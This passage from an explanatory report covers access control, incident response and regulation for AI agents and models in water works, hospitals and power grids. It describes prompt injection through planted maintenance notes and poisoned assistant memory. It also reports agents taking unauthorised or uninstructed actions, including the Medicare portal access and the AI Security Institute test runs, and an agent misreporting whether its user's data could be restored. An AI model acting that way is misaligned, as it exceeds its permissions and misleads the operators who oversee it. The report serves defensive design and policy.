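fᵢ = H(fᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Changing one old entry changes every later fingerprint. An intruder who controls the log server could recompute them all, so the works should copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system every hour. Investigators can then detect changes to any entry more than an hour old, but the chain does not show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. They should therefore compare the log with the records of the mail server and other systems the agent contacted. They should not rely on the agent's description of what happened, since Replit's agent was wrong about whether its user could restore the data.

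Backups need protection from credentials that can destroy the original. The Azure attacker also targeted backup and recovery mechanisms. Resource locks and deletion protection blocked some operations, although the stolen identity had broad permissions. The works could keep copies under a separate account, with a minimum storage period that nobody can shorten. It could also practise restoring them.

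An intact backup can still contain an attacker's changes. If an outsider planted an instruction in the maintenance records three weeks ago and the site keeps only 14 daily copies, every copy contains it. Keeping monthly copies as well would solve this, but staff would have to re-enter the legitimate changes made since the last clean copy.

The agent's memory may also be the source of the fault. Researchers at the security company Varonis found a way to plant instructions in the memory of Microsoft's Copilot assistant through a web page that it summarised. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, the instructions survived password changes and session revocation. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. An operator that gives an agent new credentials but restores its old memory may restart the attack.

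### Fail-safe, fail-secure and fail-operational

A door with an electric lock can respond to a power cut in three ways. A fail-safe door unlocks, so that people can escape a fire. A fail-secure door stays locked, which suits a vault. A fail-operational door has a battery and keeps reading cards. In a hospital, the locked state can injure people, although security staff tend to think of it as safe.

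A hypothetical hospital uses an AI component to check every prescription before a ward cabinet releases the drug. If this component fails, or staff suspect that someone has tampered with it, no single design suits everything that depends on the checker.

| Equipment | Response | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Pump that gives painkiller at a patient's request | Gives no further doses until a nurse resets it | Fail-safe |
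| Drawer of opioids for general use | Stays locked until two members of staff open it together | Fail-secure |
| Drawer of adrenaline and other urgent drugs | Opens for any nurse who logs in, using a user list stored in the cabinet | Fail-operational |

Suppose the hospital gives 300 doses an hour, 1% of them urgent, and the checker normally catches one dangerous prescription per 2,000 doses. Locking the cabinets completely for two hours would delay 600 doses and leave 6 patients without a drug they need within minutes. Keeping the cabinets working without the checker would let an average of 0.3 dangerous prescriptions past that stage, and a nurse or pharmacist may notice some of those, so locking everything is clearly worse.

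The balance changes if an intruder is altering prescriptions. If 1 in 20 is now dangerous, there will be 30 dangerous prescriptions in two hours, and the hospital may be right to hold routine drugs until a pharmacist has checked them. Urgent drugs should still be available.

Revoking access can create the same danger. If the hospital suspects an AI agent and shuts down the login system that everyone shares, doctors lose access to their patients' records. This is another reason to give the agent its own account.

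### Emergency access

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic patient information during an emergency. Hospitals must also log activity in the systems that hold this information and review the logs regularly. The rule lets each hospital choose its methods. It doesn't cover drugs, so the hospital needs its own policy for the drug cabinets.

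The common method for emergency access is called "break glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. A nurse who needs a record outside her normal permissions logs in under her own name, marks the request as an emergency and gives a reason. The system opens that patient's record for an hour and alerts a reviewer, who checks the next day whether the reason was genuine. The login service may itself have failed, so the hospital also needs a method that works without it, such as a password that staff keep in a sealed envelope and change after each use. An AI agent should not be able to invoke emergency access, since an attacker could trick it by planting text that describes an emergency.

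Exceptional access easily becomes routine. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system and concluded that staff used exceptional access too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The logs were so large, and the recorded reasons so uninformative, that auditing them for misuse was not feasible.

Reviewers should therefore look for patterns as well as misuse. If a ward uses emergency access 60 times a month, and 50 of those uses are by nurses on loan from another ward, the hospital should give nurses on loan a temporary role. Reviewers can then examine the other 10 uses properly.

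### Running the plant by hand

Handing control to people works only if they can still run the process. In a second SANS survey, only 15% of 696 practitioners thought that staff could safely run their critical processes by hand beyond 48 hours. About a third (34%) thought this partly possible, and 40% were unsure. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) contrasts these answers with those of a smaller sample of security leaders, who all expected their plants to keep running through a full compromise of office IT.

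The leaders may not have asked the people who would do the work. Only 58% said their exercises had to include plant managers and frontline engineers and operators, while 83% said they had to include IT security staff. SANS advises testing recovery plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*. Of the organisations that test yearly and include industrial systems in their recovery plans, 46% expected to restart their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are self-assessments, and well-run organisations may test more but recover faster for other reasons.

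The surveys cover the loss of control systems in general. AI adds the risk that people forget how to do the work, which CISA and ASD's ACSC list among the dangers of relying on it heavily. The best-known evidence comes from a study of doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies (Budzyń et al., 2025). The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

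Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found their manual control of the aircraft largely intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. An operator at the works would probably remember how to enter a dose but might be less sure what the dose should be.

The operators could practise by choosing the dose without the model for one shift a week, while the band and the shut-off still limit mistakes. With five operators taking turns, each would practise every five weeks. They should also test the water with a hand-held kit, because the agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. After a failure, an operator who checks only the control-room screen may be reading values from the same faulty analyser that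 gave the model bad data.

### Whether to readmit the component

The process engineer should decide whether the maintenance agent returns, because the planner misses its help most and so has a reason to be lenient. The process engineer needs to know what caused the failure and whether the agent still fails when the data engineer replays the same records in a test copy. If a planted note caused the failure, for example, removing that note is not enough, because another contractor could write a new one.

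The agent can then regain access in stages, first to read records, then to draft orders, and later to send email. Suppose it previously caused harm in 1 of every 200 tasks. If it had not improved, it would have about a 5% chance of completing 600 tasks without harm (0.995^600), so 600 clean tasks are reasonable evidence of improvement. At 40 tasks a day, this takes 15 days. An attack that depends on a rare kind of note might not occur in that time, so a clean trial is weak evidence that the agent can resist planted instructions.

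If nobody finds the cause, the works can readmit the agent with permissions narrow enough that a repeat would be tolerable, such as drafting orders without email access, or it can do without the agent. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before they adopt AI. A failure is a good time to reconsider this, because the works now knows what the component saved and what problems a week without it caused.

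## What law and official guidance require of deployers

The water works can decide whether to bring back its maintenance agent, but the law may dictate other decisions about access. If the works is in the EU, national law probably already requires it to control access to its network, and from December 2027 the AI Act may require it to assign trained people to oversee its dosing model.

A regulator can enforce a binding law with fines. A certifiable standard is not binding by itself, but an independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets it, and customers or insurers can refuse to deal with organisations that lack the certificate. No regulator enforces voluntary guidance and no auditor certifies compliance with it, although a court may use it to judge whether a deployer took reasonable care.

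### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components used in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defined a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

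The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before its date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so a works that buys a dosing model in early 2027 and does not significantly change its design could remain exempt.

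Article 15 requires providers to make a high-risk system resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance and, where appropriate, to take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It does not mention least privilege or specify who may retrain a model.

Article 26 applies to deployers, who must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
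- assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor it, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

The first duty can make a supplier's advice legally binding. If the dosing model's instructions allow only two named engineers to install updates, a works that lets anyone else do so breaches Article 26. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

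A deployer can also become a provider unintentionally if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the works connected its maintenance agent to the chlorine pump and relied on it to keep the dose safe, it would probably take on the duties in Article 15 for a language model it did not build and cannot inspect.

### Security laws that cover any software

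Older laws restrict access to the networks and data that AI components use. In the EU the main one is NIS2, a directive that covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and drinking water. It requires access control policies, multi-factor authentication where appropriate, supply-chain security, backups and incident handling. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many were late.

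If an intruder alters a waterworks' dosing model and the operator has to cut off the town's supply, the operator must send the authorities an early warning under NIS2 within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification.

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) reliability standards bind owners and operators of the North American high-voltage grid. They require an electronic perimeter around important control systems. Every outside connection that uses ordinary network protocols must pass through an identified access point, which blocks any traffic the owner has not permitted for a stated reason. People who connect remotely must use an intermediate computer and multi-factor authentication, and the owner must be able to cut off a supplier's session. When an employee leaves,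 the owner has 24 hours to remove their remote access.

These rules fit AI agents imperfectly because they define interactive remote access as access by a person. An agent that connects from outside may count as one system communicating with another, in which case it must go through the access point but not the checks designed for people. A grid company would be wise to apply those checks to agents anyway.

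US health law is better worded for this purpose because the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to restrict electronic patient information to the people and software programs they have granted access rights. An AI agent is a software program, so a hospital cannot treat the agent's access as part of a doctor's. The rule also requires a procedure for emergency access and binds suppliers that handle patient data on a hospital's behalf. In January 2025 the health department proposed stricter requirements, including multi-factor authentication and network segmentation.

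The duties for medical devices fall on manufacturers. Since March 2023, manufacturers seeking US approval for a device that can connect to the internet have had to show how they will find and fix security flaws after sale, and to supply a list of the device's software components. A hospital that buys an infusion pump benefits from these requirements but still has to decide who may change the pump's settings.

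Some US states have begun to regulate AI in critical infrastructure directly. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires a deployer to write a risk management policy when a critical AI system controls all or part of a critical facility. The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but the deployer decides which permissions to grant. This is a light form of regulation, and the rest of the Act mainly limits the state's power to restrict private computing.

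### Standards that an auditor can certify

ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, is the usual basis for certifying an organisation's access controls. Its list of controls includes access rights, privileged accounts, separation of duties, secure login and logging. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same method to AI but focuses more on risk assessment, data and suppliers than on permissions.

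A certificate under either standard covers only the scope that the organisation defines. A water company could certify its billing office and leave out the treatment works, so a customer needs to read the scope as well as the certificate. The auditor mainly checks whether the company selects and reviews its controls properly, not whether they would stop an attacker.

The ISA/IEC 62443 standards, which divide a plant into zones, are more specific about industrial systems. They define four security levels, from protection against accidental misuse to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. At the second level, a control system must authenticate software and devices as well as people. At the third, each piece of software must have its own identity, and at the fourth, the system must also be able to require two people's approval for an action. These requirements date from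 2013, well before agents based on language models, but they cover much of what such agents need.

Standards may later carry more legal weight under the AI Act. A high-risk system that meets a standard the EU has formally adopted for this purpose will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Delays in writing these standards were a main reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

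### Joint guidance from 2025 and 2026

CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK wrote the December 2025 guidance on AI in OT for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers machine learning, language models and agents, but owners can also apply it to older statistical models. The agencies advise owners to define which duties belong to them and which belong to the AI system's manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator. If these duties are unclear, old accounts may stay open because each party assumes another is closing them.

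CISA issued the guidance on zero trust in operational technology (OT) on 29 April 2026 with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State. It is mainly for US government organisations, but any OT owner can use it. It covers OT in general, so it helps more with the network around an AI component than with the component itself.

The May 2026 guidance on agents comes from ASD's ACSC, two US agencies (CISA and the NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It gives separate advice to developers, vendors and operators of agents. It recommends keeping a registry of authorised agents, refusing access to any agent or key not listed, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. TechInformed reports a survey in which 82% of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about. A security company commissioned the survey, which covered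 enterprises in general, but a registry takes so little effort that it is worth keeping even if the true figure is much lower.

NIST's advice on AI access controls is unfinished. NIST maintains a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and is preparing overlays, each of which selects and adapts controls for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and development. It provides a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive models from January 2026, but no draft for agents.

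NIST removed "AI" from the project's name on 20 October 2026 to follow an executive order of 29 September that requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead. Under the new usage, even the works' small dosing model is an "SI system". The older documents still use "AI", so anyone looking for US guidance has to search for both terms.

### The US practices for uninstructed actions

NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents on 16 October 2026. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that posed a foreseeable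 or imminent risk of a control incident.

Because the definition excludes adversaries, it is hard to apply early in an incident. An email that leaks the works' asset list is probably a control incident if the maintenance agent sent it as a shortcut towards some goal, but not if the agent was following instructions in a planted note. The works has to cut off the agent's access before it knows which happened, so the definition is more useful for classifying incidents afterwards than for responding to them.

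The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Operators should limit agents' access, discard infrastructure after one use where possible, and route network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations. They should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations. Before restarting an agent after an incident, they should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. They should also notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if those systems were not its final target.

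The practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA emphasised agents that are not yet in use and have reduced safeguards. The agencies say deployers may also find the practices applicable. A waterworks cannot preserve the weights of a model that runs on a supplier's computers, but it can keep its own logs of calls and refusals.

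Keeping detailed evidence can conflict with privacy rules and with the sensible practice of deleting employees' queries after a fixed period. The National Law Review's lawyers recommend resolving such conflicts before an incident. The works could delete its logs after six months, the minimum retention period under the AI Act, but pause deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the co-founder of a security company, argues that the practices neglect outsiders harmed by an agent. By its count, four AI laboratories disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. The article also says the practices recommend monitoring the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but not identities and access tokens. This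 is a gap for deployers, because a company that rents an agent often cannot see the agent's reasoning but owns the records of its own login and mail systems.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide to address AI. One part would cover cyberattacks that involve AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

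### The measures that recur

| Instrument | Who must comply | Main access measures | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Resilience to tampering, human oversight, logs, suspension | Binding | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Access policies, multi-factor login, supplier security, backups | Binding through national law | National laws due October 2024 |
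| NERC CIP | High-voltage grid owners and operators | Network perimeter, controlled remote access, prompt revocation | Binding | First approved in 2008, revised since |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Health-care organisations and their data suppliers | Access rights for people and programs, unique user IDs, logs | Binding | Since 2005 for most |
| US device security law | Manufacturers of connected medical devices | Plan for fixing flaws, list of software components | Binding | March 2023 |
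| Montana Right to Compute Act | Deployers of AI that controls critical facilities | Risk management policy | Binding | 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Organisations that choose certification | Access rights, separated duties, logs; AI risk assessment | Certifiable | 2022 and 2023 (current editions) |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Plants and suppliers that adopt it | Zones, identity for software, graded authentication | Certifiable | System requirements from 2013 |
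| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Nobody; for infrastructure owners | Pushing data out of OT, supplier terms, human oversight | Voluntary | December 2025 |
| Joint guidance on zero trust in OT | Nobody; mainly for US government bodies | Segmentation, jump hosts, time-limited access | Voluntary | April 2026 |
| Joint guidance on agents | Nobody; for developers, vendors and operators | Agent identities, least privilege, approval of high-impact actions | Voluntary | May 2026 |
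| NIST control overlays | Nobody yet | Adapted catalogue controls | Unfinished | Outline of January 2026 |
| US practices on agent incidents | Nobody; mainly for AI laboratories | Listed destinations, shutdown, tested containment | Voluntary | October 2026 |

Five measures for deployers recur in binding laws, certifiable standards and voluntary guidance: giving access only to identified and authorised principals, using strong authentication for remote access, logging what happens, controlling suppliers' access, and preparing to contain and recover from incidents. No single instrument contains every detail, but a deployer that lacked any of these measures would struggle to argue that it had followed normal practice.

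Controls designed specifically for agents, such as approval of individual actions, limits on delegation to sub-agents and defences against prompt injection, appear mainly in guidance rather than in law. The AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, but the older security laws do not.

### A model that only advises

The dosing model cannot change the dose, so its supplier might argue that it is not high-risk. The AI Act exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm and has a limited role, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for somebody else's assessment. A supplier that concludes its system is exempt must document that conclusion before selling the system.

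The argument is probably too weak for the dosing model. Chlorine makes the water safe to drink, and an operator who accepts all 96 recommendations a day has in effect let the model set the dose. The supplier's best reply is that an operator makes the final decision, while the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) describe safety components as systems that directly protect people or infrastructure. Courts have not settled the point, and it would be prudent for the works to treat the model as high-risk.

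Other advisory models are easier to classify. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. They identify the risk that the company replaces equipment too early. If that is the worst likely result, the model is hardly a safety component, although that would change if a hospital relied on the generator and staff stopped inspecting it.

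US rules also depend on how much people rely on the advice. Software that advises doctors can fall outside the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A sepsis model that shows only a score would probably fail this condition. Under the grid standards, equipment can qualify for protection if its misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that advises control-room staff minute by minute could meet that test even if it cannot operate a switch.

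### A model used only for cyber defence

Under the AI Act's recitals, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. A model that searches the works' network traffic for intruders would therefore not be high-risk under the critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding.

The exclusion is reasonable for a model that only raises alarms, but less so for a security agent that can disconnect the control-room screens. Such an agent may have more authority over the plant than the dosing model, yet the Act would attach fewer duties to it.

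NIS2 partly fills this gap by requiring the works to secure the network that the agent runs on and can affect. The North American grid standards fill more of it, because they treat systems that control or monitor access to the electronic perimeter as a protected category. A grid company therefore has to control access to its cyber-defence model even if the model could not cause a blackout.

The exclusion also depends on the word "solely". If the works starts to use the same model to detect failing pumps and protect the water supply, the model has a second purpose and the works has to classify it again. This change of purpose might also make the works the model's provider.

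### Low-risk tasks in critical sectors

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also note in the same guidance that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". Both statements can hold if the agents do routine work in important organisations, such as sorting a power company's invoices. But an agent that supports a mission-critical capability probably does some higher-risk work.

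Reports suggest that many deployers do not follow the advice. According to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*, the agencies warn that AI agents already act on networks inside critical infrastructure, and that most organisations give them more access than they can safely oversee. The agencies do not publish a count of these agents. The SANS survey's figure of 26% for AI deployments that can write to control systems covers all kinds of AI, not only agents. Malik and colleagues document an example of agents on a cloud provider's network, though the agents' permissions excluded the most dangerous writes.

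The guidance also allows more ambitious use. It recommends that agents gain access and autonomy in stages, and that people approve system resets and the deletion of critical records. This advice would be unnecessary if agents were limited to tasks no riskier than drafting routine emails. The low-risk rule is best read as a starting point, and a deployer may go beyond it once it has evidence that its controls work. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all, because eliminating it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

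### The case for and against mandatory rules

One reason to require access limits by law is that a failure can harm people other than the deployer. A water company saves money by giving an agent broad access, but the town suffers if the agent contaminates its water or cuts off its supply. Excess access also goes unnoticed until something goes wrong, so even customers who can choose their supplier can't pick the more careful one. A law can also help small deployers, because a manufacturer can refuse a small company's contract terms but must meet its legal duties to everyone.

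Voluntary rules look weakest on reporting. OpenAI told the agency concerned about its agent's access to the Medicare portal 30 days after discovering it. A 24-hour reporting rule like the one in NIS2 would not have helped if it bound only the victim, because a victim cannot report an intrusion it does not know about. The organisation that runs the agent should have a duty to tell the people affected.

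Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* makes a related case for standard reports of near-misses. It describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, with no known harm. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the result is not a failure rate for ordinary products, but other organisations could still learn from the institute's account. The US practices encourage such sharing but create no legal duty to report, so most public reports will probably come from organisations that are already open.

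The strongest objection to mandatory rules is that nobody yet knows which AI-specific controls work best. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands shown to them. Even a seemingly cautious law requiring a person to approve every action by an agent could therefore have made deployers spend money on approvals that achieve little and given them false confidence. Laws also change slowly, and the EU had to postpone its high-risk rules for critical infrastructure by 16 months before they took effect.

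Cost is another objection, particularly for small organisations. If compliance costs a water company €60,000 a year whatever its size, that is €3 per customer for a company with 20,000 customers and 3 cents for one with 2 million. Strict rules can also be unsafe in OT if they force an owner to install software that an old controller cannot run. Many laws therefore require measures to be "appropriate" or "proportionate", which avoids absurd results but leaves companies unsure what an inspector will accept.

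Opponents of new rules can also point out that existing rules cover much of the problem. ASD's ACSC recommends managing AI security within established cyber security frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline. This approach works for accounts, logs and supplier access, but rules written for human users may not cover AI agents, as the grid standards' definition of remote access shows.

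On balance, there is a good case for legally requiring deployers to adopt the five recurring measures and to tell affected parties about incidents. These requirements are well tested, and lawmakers could extend them to agents largely by replacing "person" with "person or program", as the HIPAA rule already does. The case for requiring particular methods, such as approval prompts, AI judges or elastic permissions, is much weaker. Regulators could instead require deployers of high-risk components to test whichever controls they choose and report the results, which would also produce some of the missing evidence.
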